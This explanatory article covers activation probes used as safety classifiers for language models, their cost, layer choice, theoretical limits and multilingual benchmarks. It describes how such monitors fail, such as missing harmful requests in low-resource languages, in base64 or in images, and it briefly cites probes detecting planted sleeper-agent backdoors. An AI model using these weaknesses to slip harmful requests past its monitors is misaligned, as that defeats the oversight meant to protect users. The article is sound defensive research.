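# Safety classifiers that read a model's internal activations: how reliable they are and what access they need

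## How a classifier reads a model's hidden states

A safety classifier sorts requests to a large language model, and often the model's answers, into harmless and harmful. The provider then blocks the harmful ones or sends them on for a closer check. Most safety classifiers read text. An activation classifier, which researchers usually call a probe, instead reads the vectors of numbers that the language model computes while it processes the request. The model has to compute those vectors anyway to answer, so the check adds almost no computation. Google runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes probes as an increasingly common monitor for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools.

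### From a request to a score

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives "how to kill the lights in my room?" as an example of a harmless instruction. A filter that looks for dangerous words would flag it because it contains "kill". Researchers call harmless prompts that are worded like harmful ones "hard negatives".

A language model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every one of them:

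new vector = old vector + attention term + MLP term

The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron, a small network) processes each token's vector separately. The result for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Because attention can't use later tokens, the hidden state at "kill" is the same whether the sentence continues with "the lights" or "my neighbour". A probe can only tell the two sentences apart by reading a later token.

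Llama-3.3-70B, the open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained their main probes, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state. A ten-token question therefore produces 800 hidden states and more than 6.5 million numbers. The simplest probe, a linear one, takes a single hidden state from that pile and computes

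score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. A function usually maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags the request if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. On Llama-3.3-70B, such a probe has 8,193 parameters, compared with the model's 70 billion. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction the hidden state lies.

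To train the probe, a developer runs prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless" through the language model, stores the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Training the probe does not change the base model, which is the language model whose hidden states the probe reads. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

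A simpler way to obtain w is to subtract the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts, as Zhao and colleagues do. The resulting vector is the harmfulness direction, and it can serve as w. The subtraction ignores how widely prompts scatter within each class. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), a workshop paper, corrects for this scatter and gains only 0.5 to 0.8 points of F1, a score that combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of flags that are right.

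### Counting the errors

At any threshold, a classifier has a detection rate, which is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

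A classifier with a good AUROC can still wrongly flag many users' requests, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 of the harmful requests, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 11 in 12 of its 1,089 flags are therefore false positives.

A 1% false-alarm rate is tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check, because 999 false alarms then use only a little computing time, but it is far too high if a flag blocks the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents a classifier system for the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or about 50 requests in 100,000.

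The false positive rate also depends as much on the traffic as on the classifier. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe threshold that stopped 1% of the prompts in a general collection of instructions but 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. A claim of "1% false positives" for a probe should therefore specify the prompts used to measure it.

### Which layer and which tokens

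A probe can read any layer, and how well it works depends heavily on which one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compares a probe at layer 16, which separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, with one at layer 8, which reached only 0.643. The layer 8 probe scored 0.866 at telling two harmless collections of text apart, so it was mostly detecting topic. Mohammad and Bayazıt found a compatible pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Up to about layer 8, the hidden states of harmful prompts barely move along the harmfulness direction, and after that they move steadily further.

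Deeper layers don't always work better, though. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one probe per layer on the small model Qwen3-4B. The middle layers gave the best results, with an F1 of around 79, and the last layer scored lower. They attribute this to early layers capturing words and grammar, middle layers building up meaning, and the last layers turning that meaning back into a prediction of the next token. Combining the most useful entries from all layers added another 8 points. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest. No theory identifies the best layer in advance, so developers try several and keep the one that performs best.

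The choice of token also affects what a classifier detects. The last token is the obvious candidate because attention there has had access to the whole request, but chat models add special template tokens after the user's words, so "last" can mean the end of the user's text or the end of the template. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of the user's text group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template group by whether the model is going to refuse. A probe at the end of the template may therefore look like a harm detector while mostly predicting refusals, which differ from harmfulness whenever the model refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one.

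A probe can instead use all the tokens, which researchers call pooling. The simplest form averages the scores of all the tokens. McKenzie and colleagues tried six designs, and the last-token probe did consistently poorly. The best three were the plain average and two weighted averages. One of the weighted averages, the attention probe, learns a second vector that sets how much each token counts. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes of a conversation often requires context from all of its tokens.

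Averaging token scores can miss a short harmful passage in a long input. If a 10,000-token document has 50 harmful tokens that score 6 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.96, so the document passes a threshold of 0. Using the maximum score would catch it, but a single stray word could then raise an alarm. Kramár and colleagues work with designs between these two.

Developers can also change the hidden state a classifier reads by adding text to the prompt. David and Fomin append a short instruction after the user's text, telling the model to classify the input, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. They then discard the added text so that it doesn't affect the answer to the user. On kinds of attack absent from the training data, this raised the AUROC by up to about 4 points on two of three models. It had little effect on the third, which already had a near-maximum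 AUROC. The probe ranked inputs as well with an instruction to sort them into "A" or "B" as with one that named the classes malicious and benign. This result is a good reason not to claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself, and David and Fomin avoid that claim.

### Probes and guard models

The usual alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model that reads the text of a request or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Developers typically build guard models, such as Llama Guard, by training a general model further on labelled conversations.

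A guard model has to process the whole text itself. Under McKenzie and colleagues' formulas for estimating computation, a monitor built on Llama-3.1-8B needs about 8 trillion arithmetic operations for a 500-token request, while an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8 million, roughly a millionth as many. Mohammad and Bayazıt put the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter guard model at about 14 GB, and for their own detector, which stores one direction for each of 32 layers, at 262 KB.

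The factor of a million assumes, as McKenzie and colleagues state, that the base model is already running on the same text to answer it. Someone who ran a base model only to feed the probe would lose most of the saving in compute. Jiao and colleagues made the comparison for that case and estimated that guard models need about four times the compute of their classifier, because a guard generates its verdict token by token.

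The evidence on accuracy is less clear. Jiao and colleagues report an average F1 of 86.3 for their classifier on Llama-3.1-8B, against 77.0 for the guard model built from the same base. However, they trained their classifier on the training portions of the seven benchmarks used in the comparison and ran the guard model as released, which favors their classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report a more modest result in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, where their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the base model. That is still good performance for a method that adds almost no computation, and it explains why developers like to run a probe first and a more compute-intensive classifier after it. Anthropic says that its first generation of classifiers raised compute costs by 23.7% and that the successor,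 which has a linear probe as its first stage, adds about 1%.

Who can use each kind of classifier depends on the access it needs. A guard model needs only the text, so it works with black-box access, meaning access only to a model's inputs and outputs. A hospital that builds a service on a proprietary model can therefore place a guard model in front of it without asking anyone. A probe is a white-box method, meaning that it needs the model's internals, in this case the activations. The provider of a proprietary model has access to these, but the hospital normally does not, although access comes in degrees. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything in it, and so can use a probe.

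A probe also works only with the base model it was trained on. The weights in w are fitted to that model's hidden states and mean nothing when applied to another model's, so a provider that replaces the model has to train the probe again. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes for Llama-3.1-8B with less than 0.2% of the base model's parameters, and lists the lack of any test on other models among its limitations.

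### From diagnostic tool to safety monitor

Linear probes were originally a tool for studying image-recognition networks, not a safety device. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The probes did not influence the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the error of a probe that had to name the object in the picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, with almost no increases along the way. They also built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. It trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed half was doing nothing useful.

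A probe that scores a model's hidden states becomes a classifier once someone sets a threshold for the score. In an early safety example, Anthropic researchers tested linear probes on "sleeper agent" models, which they had deliberately trained to behave well until a hidden trigger appeared. The probes predicted when the models would switch to the bad behaviour, with AUROC scores above 99%. They were trained on very little data, consisting of generic pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often probes would detect a bad intention that arose on its own.

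McKenzie and colleagues ran a test closer to everyday monitoring. They trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This category is broader than harm, since a patient's question about medication is high-stakes but innocent. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 8,000 training examples, about 4,900 in English and the rest in Hindi, German and French. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that could be classified by a single word. They then tested the probes on six datasets quite unlike the training data, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations involving software tools.

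The attention probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. Medium-sized language models (8 to 12 billion parameters) used as text monitors scored about the same, and the largest text monitors scored higher. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting noticeably improved the probes.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best text monitor detected 55%. These rates are compatible with an AUROC above 0.9. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.916 would imply a detection rate of only about 35% at that threshold. In the example of 100,000 requests, a detection rate of 43% means 43 correct flags and 999 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the text monitors could be used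 alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and they recommend probes as a first filter.

Even these figures may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although human checks mostly agreed with the labels. Half the test cases were high-stakes and none were ambiguous, whereas live traffic contains many ambiguous cases. The probes did worse than nearly all the text monitors on the mental health posts, and the researchers do not know why. Some failures seem to come from sensitivity to particular words. For example, a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" was classified as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". But a classifier based only on word statistics did far worse overall, so the probes were using more than vocabulary.

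All of these results come from base models that handle the language of the test well, run by people who could read every layer. The classifier computes w·h + b, so it needs a hidden state h that represents what the input means, and someone must be able to read h. If the base model produces nearly the same h for a harmful request and a harmless one, perhaps because the request is in a language it barely represents, no choice of w will separate them, however good the training labels. For a proprietary model, the party with access to h is usually the company that sells it.

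## What theory says such a classifier can and cannot detect

An activation classifier can use only the information about the request that the base model retains in h. Information theory makes this limit exact, but the exact version helps surprisingly little in determining what the classifier can detect.

### The data processing inequality

Let X be the text of a request, H the hidden states that the model computes from it, and Y the label, harmful or harmless. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. If half of all requests are harmful, the uncertainty before reading is one bit, and a text that always settles the question carries the whole bit. The model computes H from X and has no other source of information about Y. It follows that

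I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is the data processing inequality. Processing can lose information about Y but cannot add any. The probe's score therefore cannot contain more information about Y than H does. A guard model starts from X, so it avoids any loss inside the base model, but the same limit applies to its own hidden states.

The loss from X to H is close to zero in every language, including those the model handles badly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model consists of smooth operations, this function is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it. Some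 parameter setting always gives the two prompts different hidden states, which rules out the first case. The paper also shows that ordinary training does not push a model into the thin set. Experiments on six models found no collisions in billions of comparisons. The proof does not cover quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that if no two sentences share a hidden state, the hidden states hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentences do. By this measure, the hidden states for a request in Yoruba contain as much information about whether it is harmful as the text does, even if the model doesn't understand Yoruba. Hidden states keep nearly all of the text's information both in languages where probes work and in languages where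 they fail, so this measure can't explain the difference. The paper concludes that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

### Information that a small classifier cannot use

Recovering the text from the hidden states takes a lot of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm rebuilds a prompt one token at a time, running candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed hidden state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently, since there is only one correct answer. Someone could in principle recover a Yoruba request this way and give it to a translator. A linear probe cannot recover the text, because it computes only one weighted sum.

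Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this restriction into the definition of information. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. Each predictor assigns a probability to each label, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. Then

usable information from H to Y = lowest loss in V without H − lowest loss in V with H

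If half of the requests are harmful, the best prediction without H is always 50%, which has a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe always assigns 90% probability to the true label, its loss is 0.15 bits, and the linearly usable information is the difference, 0.85 bits. When V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with encrypted text. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain message, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader without that computing power can use almost none of the information. Decryption makes it usable, so computation can create usable information, and the data processing inequality does not hold for it. Probes are useful for the same reason. When a model handles a language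 well, its layers turn text into vectors from which a weighted sum can pick out harmfulness. When it handles the language badly, the vectors may still hold that information in a form that is hard for a weighted sum to use, as with ciphertext.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the information can also be present in a form that a linear probe misses but a nonlinear classifier can use. Suppose two entries of h are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and a request is harmful exactly when they differ. Together they determine the label, so their mutual information with it is one bit. But no weighted sum of the entries ranks harmful requests against harmless ones better than chance, and the linearly usable information is zero. A classifier that multiplied the two entries would make no errors.

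Usable information increases in a real model when David and Fomin append an instruction to each request. In one analysis on Gemma-4-12B, they tested probes on a source of attacks absent from the training data, and the instruction raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. The instruction is the same for every request, so it carries no information about which ones are harmful. It changes what the model computes, and therefore how much information a linear probe can use. Llama and Qwen had little to gain, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. David and Fomin stress that the overall gain is in how well the probe ranks inputs, and that setting the right threshold is a separate problem the instruction does not solve.

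A more flexible classifier can use more of what h contains, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe whatever its size. Researchers who want to know what a model represents usually advise keeping probes simple, because they worry that a large probe will learn the task by itself. A safety team has no reason to care whether the probe learned the task itself, but it does need enough labelled data. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample, and the bound loosens as the family of predictors becomes more complex. A flexible probe therefore tends to need more labelled examples, which are hardest to find in low-resource languages, meaning those with little text in the training data. At the extreme, a classifier that could use everything in h would have to supply the understanding of the language that the base model lacks, and a guard model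 would then be the simpler choice.

### Success without understanding

A probe can also score well without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell a harmful English dataset from a harmless one, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, mostly scored above 95% on the same task. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, scored 94% to 98%. Neither method can depend much on an understanding of harm. On harmful prompts from another collection, the accuracy of the last-layer probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 41.7%. Probes also flagged many harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

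The models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. Wang and colleagues infer that the models have the relevant knowledge and the probes fail to use it. This is plausible and fits David and Fomin's finding that asking a model to classify an input makes the input easier to classify. But the comparison used standard benchmark datasets, which are the kind that word counts also separate well, so the high accuracy is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. The probes' training data are also part of the problem, because a probe trained only on harmful questions and everyday instructions can tell them apart by wording and doesn't need to learn anything subtler.

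Such cues make results in other languages hard to interpret. If a Swahili request keeps the English word "malware", a probe trained on English may flag it even if the model understood little of the rest. Replacing the word with a Swahili expression removes the cue. A probe can therefore have a high detection rate in a language the model understands poorly, or a low one even when the hidden states contain the information needed for detection.

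### One miss rate, two causes

A probe can have a low detection rate because its scores are shifted relative to the threshold or because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, and these problems need different fixes. For example, a probe's scores might follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each class, with a threshold of 1.5 that works well for English. In language A, harmful and harmless prompts both score 2 points lower than in English. In language B, only harmful prompts score 2 points lower.

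| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average score, harmless | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Caught at threshold 1.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Falsely flagged at 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.02% | 6.7% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.760 |
| Caught at threshold −0.5 | almost 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Falsely flagged at −0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 69.1% |

The AUROC depends only on the gap between the two averages. For a gap of d standard deviations, it equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In language A the gap is still 3 standard deviations, so the probe ranks prompts as well as it does in English and only the threshold is wrong. Moving the threshold to −0.5 restores the English error rates.

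In language B, the gap between the two averages shrinks to 1, and no threshold lets the probe perform as well as it does in English. With a threshold of −0.5, the probe catches 93.3% of harmful prompts but also flags 69.1% of harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the averages, it catches 69.1% of harmful prompts and flags 30.9% of harmless ones.

Someone who tests only harmful prompts at the standard threshold sees 30.9% in both languages and can't tell which problem they have. To find out, they need labelled harmless prompts in the same language and must compute the AUROC for each language separately. In an equal mixture of English and language A, the AUROC drops to 0.93 because it also compares harmful prompts in A, which average 1, with harmless English ones, which average 0. The drop looks like a loss of discrimination, although the probe has lost none in either language.

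Repairing A takes only a few labelled examples, which are enough to estimate where the threshold belongs. The threshold must be specific to the language, because with a threshold of −0.5 the same probe would flag 69.1% of harmless English prompts. The system must therefore recognize the language of each request, which is awkward when users mix languages in a sentence.

Language B needs a different score. Overlap in one score doesn't prove that the classes overlap in h, because w·h + b measures h along only one direction. A developer can retrain the probe on examples from the language, read another layer, or try a nonlinear classifier. If none of these separates the classes, the developer can still improve the base model or use a guard model that handles the language better.

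Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make the same distinction in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They recommend calibration for the first problem and better representation learning for the second, and they measured a downward shift like the one in language A. Real scores are less tidy than these, and a language can have both problems at once.

### Whether incomprehension limits the harm

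The probe fails on requests that the base model does not understand. These misses would arguably do no damage, because a model cannot help with a request it does not understand.

This reply is right in the extreme case. If the model can't understand a language at all, its answer to a request for a poison recipe in that language will be meaningless too. If the model partly understands the language, the reply must also assume that any understanding good enough for useful help is good enough to push the score over the threshold. The theory doesn't guarantee this. Language A is a counterexample, because the probe separates harmful from harmless prompts as well as it does in English but still misses 69.1% of the harmful ones.

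A model may also understand a request well enough to help with it even when the classifier misses it. The model may need only the gist, and the user can ask for the answer in English. The classifier flags the request only if the hidden state falls on the correct side of a boundary that the developer may have fitted mostly to English examples. A probe on a middle layer also reads the hidden state before the remaining layers have processed the request, and the model may even restate the request in English as it writes the answer. Running the classifier on the answer as well would catch some of these cases. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) cites a related explanation for unsafe answers, called "mismatched generalization", in which a model's abilities extend to more settings than its safety training does because the general training data are more varied.

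Aziz and colleagues' measurements are relevant to the premise but don't settle it. The three models they tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of those low-resource languages, the same models answered 23% to 35% of questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. Poor comprehension evidently does not stop a model from responding. But Aziz and colleagues counted refusals and did not measure whether the other responses were useful. A proper test would check whether each answer to a request that the classifier missed was useful.

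The reply also applies only to deliberate misuse. When a patient asks about a dose in a language the model handles poorly, that weakness may itself cause harm by producing a fluent but wrong answer.

The AUROC doesn't measure the false alarm rate at a given threshold either. A provider that notices the low detection rate in language B and lowers the threshold to −0.5 will flag about 69% of harmless requests. Scores can also shift upwards. If harmful prompts in some language averaged 5 and harmless ones 2, the probe would flag 69.1% of harmless requests at the original threshold, with the AUROC still at 0.983. Qwen2.5-7B illustrates how weak separation can affect users. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, it refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts and almost as large a share of harmless ones (39.8%). These were refusals by the model itself, not flags from a classifier, and the automatic judge tended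 to overcount them slightly.

The model's poor answers to these users are only a partial defense of the reply, because a mediocre answer in one's own language can still be useful. Users lose little only when the answer would have been nearly useless. If a flag leads to human review or a suspended account, the user faces that consequence regardless of how good the answer would have been.

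## Benchmark tests across languages, images and speech

Verma and colleagues built OmniGuard to detect harmful requests in 53 natural languages, 20 encodings, images and speech, and their test of it is among the widest of an activation classifier outside English. A version titled *MULTIGUARD* (2025) appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The design relies on evidence that some layers of a language model give a sentence and its translation similar hidden states. A classifier that reads such a layer could learn to detect harmful requests from examples in some languages and then detect them in others.

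### Finding a layer that languages share

Verma and colleagues ran English sentences and their translations through Llama-3.3-70B and represented each sentence by the average of its tokens' hidden states at a given layer. They compared these averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Let eᵢ be the vector for English sentence i, lᵢ the vector for its translation, and N the number of pairs. The score of a layer is then

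U-Score = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1/(N(N−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and the second is the average similarity between a sentence and the translation of a different sentence. The second term is subtracted because all hidden states in a layer may point in roughly the same direction. If the two averages are 0.90 and 0.85, the U-Score is only 0.05, and the layer barely distinguishes one meaning from another.

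Computing the U-Score requires translated sentences but no harm labels. The score peaked at layer 57 of Llama-3.3-70B. It was much lower for the encodings, which include base64 (text rewritten as a string of letters and digits) and Caesar ciphers (every letter shifted along the alphabet). Verma and colleagues applied the same formula to pairs of images and captions to choose layer 22 of 28 in the vision-language model Molmo-7B, and to pairs of recordings and transcripts to choose layer 21 of 32 in the speech model LLaMA-Omni-8B.

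The choice of layer made a large difference to accuracy. On four test sets that contain both harmful and harmless text, the classifier's average accuracy was 64.42% at layer 10, 73.4% at layer 57, 68.26% at layer 75 and 59.05% at the last layer. On Ukrainian text, accuracy at the last layer was 51.2%, about the same as guessing. Verma and colleagues compared only these four layers, so the layer they chose using the U-Score is a good one but may not be the best.

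### Training on half of the languages

The classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. For Llama-3.3-70B, it has about 4.3 million parameters, many more than a linear probe but far fewer than a guard model.

The training data started as 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful. Verma and colleagues translated these into 52 other languages with Google Translate and converted them into the 20 encodings using fixed rules. They trained on 37 of the 73 versions, including Swahili and Maori, and held out the other 36, including Zulu, Amharic, Lao and base64.

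OmniGuard's accuracy averaged 86.22% across the 53 natural languages and 73.06% across the 20 encodings. Among the natural languages, it averaged 88.25% for high-resource languages and 85.56% for low-resource ones. It averaged 88.31% for images and 93.09% for speech.

OmniGuard flagged at least 98.8% of images in which the text of a harmful request was rotated, mirrored or otherwise disguised, but only 0.40% of images showing the request in base64. Without the base64 test set, its image average would be 97.1%.

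### What "accuracy" means in these tests

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. If a test set contains only harmful prompts, accuracy equals the detection rate, and a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. Verma and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, so the meaning of their accuracy figures depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test sets.

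One of the comparison models, a guard model from the HarmBench project, hardly ever flagged anything, so its accuracy on a test set is close to the share of harmless text in that set. Its accuracy was 0.22% or less on nine of the thirteen text sets, so those nine must consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. The other four are mixed. The table compares OmniGuard with PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages.

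| Test set | Harmless share (estimate) | Accuracy if everything is flagged | OmniGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine harmful-only sets, average | about 0% | about 100% | 91.0% | 73.4% |
| Thai tweets | 39% | 61% | 68.7% | 70.5% |
| Ukrainian toxicity | 50% | 50% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| Jigsaw comments, translated | 49% | 51% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Toxic Text, translated | 50% | 50% | 75.1% | 76.5% |

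OmniGuard's 86.22% is an average over seven translated sets, five of which contain only harmful prompts. A detector that flagged every message in every language would score about 86% on the same sets, so the average alone doesn't show that OmniGuard can distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The same problem affects the comparison on encodings. The guard model AegisGuard, in its stricter setting, beat OmniGuard there by 10 points, but its score of 83.21% is also close to what a detector would get by flagging everything.

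The mixed sets show that OmniGuard does distinguish the two, though not very well. When half of a set is harmless,

accuracy = ½ × detection rate + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

An accuracy of 73.1% on the Ukrainian set therefore means that OmniGuard's detection rate was about 46 percentage points higher than its false positive rate. It could have caught 91% of the toxic texts, as it did on the harmful-only sets, while also flagging 45% of the harmless ones, or caught 47% of the toxic texts while flagging only 1% of the harmless ones. In Thai, OmniGuard beat flagging everything by less than 8 points.

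Some of this shortfall may come from the labels, which mark tweets and comments in the mixed sets as toxic or not. A rude comment differs from a request for help with a crime. PolyGuard's similar scores also suggest that the sets are hard. But PolyGuard did better than OmniGuard on all four mixed sets and worse on the harmful-only average, partly because it fails on encodings. OmniGuard's claim to the highest accuracy depends on how many harmful-only sets go into the average.

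The harmful-only sets also make the decline outside English look smaller than it is. On the five that Verma and colleagues translated, OmniGuard's average score across all 73 languages and encodings was only 3 to 4 points below its English score. On the mixed Jigsaw comments, its accuracy fell from 93.2% in English to 76.7%. If the detection rate on those comments also fell by about 3 points, the false positive rate must have risen by about 30 points. Otherwise, OmniGuard missed far more toxic comments in other languages. Users would notice either change, but a test made up only of harmful requests shows neither.

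The results on held-out languages are more encouraging. In the 36 languages and encodings absent from its training data, OmniGuard scored 72.8% on the Jigsaw comments and 71.4% on Toxic Text, less than 4 points below its averages for all 73 languages and encodings. Flagging everything would score about 50%. This is the best evidence in the paper that a classifier can apply some of what it learned about harm to a new language.

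Even the mixed sets may overstate a classifier's accuracy if they contain few hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of such texts. One of OmniGuard's own tests also has a mismatch between its two classes. Verma and colleagues rewrote harmful and harmless texts as computer code, a format absent from the training data. Accuracy was close to 50% at first and rose to nearly 100% after fewer than five labelled examples. The harmful texts were requests from the AdvBench collection and the harmless ones were Jigsaw comments, so a classifier could separate them by learning to tell requests from comments.

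### Detection and the model's own comprehension

To see whether detection depends on comprehension, Verma and colleagues plotted OmniGuard's accuracy in each language against Llama-3.3-70B's own accuracy at the simple task of judging whether a sentence in that language is positive or negative in sentiment. The two accuracies generally rise together, and both are lower for encodings than for natural languages. Yet detection accuracy can be fairly high even where sentiment accuracy is near the 50% expected from guessing.

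These exceptions could mean that the hidden states contain information about harm that a classifier can use but the model can't turn into a correct answer. The sentiment task requires the model to follow an instruction and produce a label, while the classifier only needs to detect the right pattern in h. The exceptions could also come from the scoring, because a classifier that flags nearly everything in a language it can't process would still score about 86% on the translated sets. Reporting AUROC for each language would distinguish these explanations, since flagging everything doesn't raise AUROC.

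Verma and colleagues acknowledge that if the base model does not understand an input, OmniGuard "might not be able to detect if the input is harmful". They add that existing approaches have the same limitation. A developer can, however, choose a guard model that supports the language in question. They also describe OmniGuard as "inapplicable to closed-source models", since it needs access to hidden states.

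### A separate classifier for each language

OmniGuard uses one classifier for all languages, so a poor result in one language can come from a misplaced threshold or from overlap between the safe and unsafe classes. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues largely avoid this ambiguity in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (2026, presented at the language-processing conference EACL) by training a separate linear classifier for each of 16 non-English languages.

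For each language they took 200 labelled prompts, half of them unsafe. At every layer they computed the direction that best separates the two class averages relative to the scatter within each class. They then picked the layer where this direction gave the highest AUROC on 100 other prompts, and fitted a linear classifier to the hidden states there. The table gives F1 scores in five of the languages for logistic regression, one of the two fitting methods they used.

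| Language | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.835 | 0.780 | 0.714 | 0.763 |
| Chinese | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.777 | 0.758 |
| Czech | 0.801 | 0.762 | 0.622 | 0.757 |
| Hindi | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.630 | 0.623 |
| Arabic | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.683 | 0.641 |

On Llama-3.2-3B, German ranked highest of the 16 languages and Arabic lowest. Each language had its own direction and threshold, so a shift in scores like language A's in the earlier example can't explain the gap. The classes seem harder to separate in Arabic, although differences in translation quality could contribute.

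Among the 16 languages, the classifier built on Qwen2-1.5B scored lowest in Czech and highest in Chinese. The one built on Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, had an F1 0.14 higher in Czech. The language, prompt source and training procedure were the same, so the difference must come mostly from the base models. This fits the view that a classifier inherits its base model's strengths and weaknesses in each language. It is cleaner evidence than OmniGuard's plot because Ermellino and colleagues trained every classifier in the language of the test.

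F1 scores of around 0.7 on this benchmark are weak evidence of detection. If half of the test prompts are unsafe, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.667. The researchers also tested gte-large-en, a model that turns English text into vectors. In Thai, it reached 0.736 with logistic regression but only 0.529 with a support vector machine, another way of fitting a linear classifier. Because the score depends so heavily on the fitting method, it is little evidence of whether the model understands Thai.

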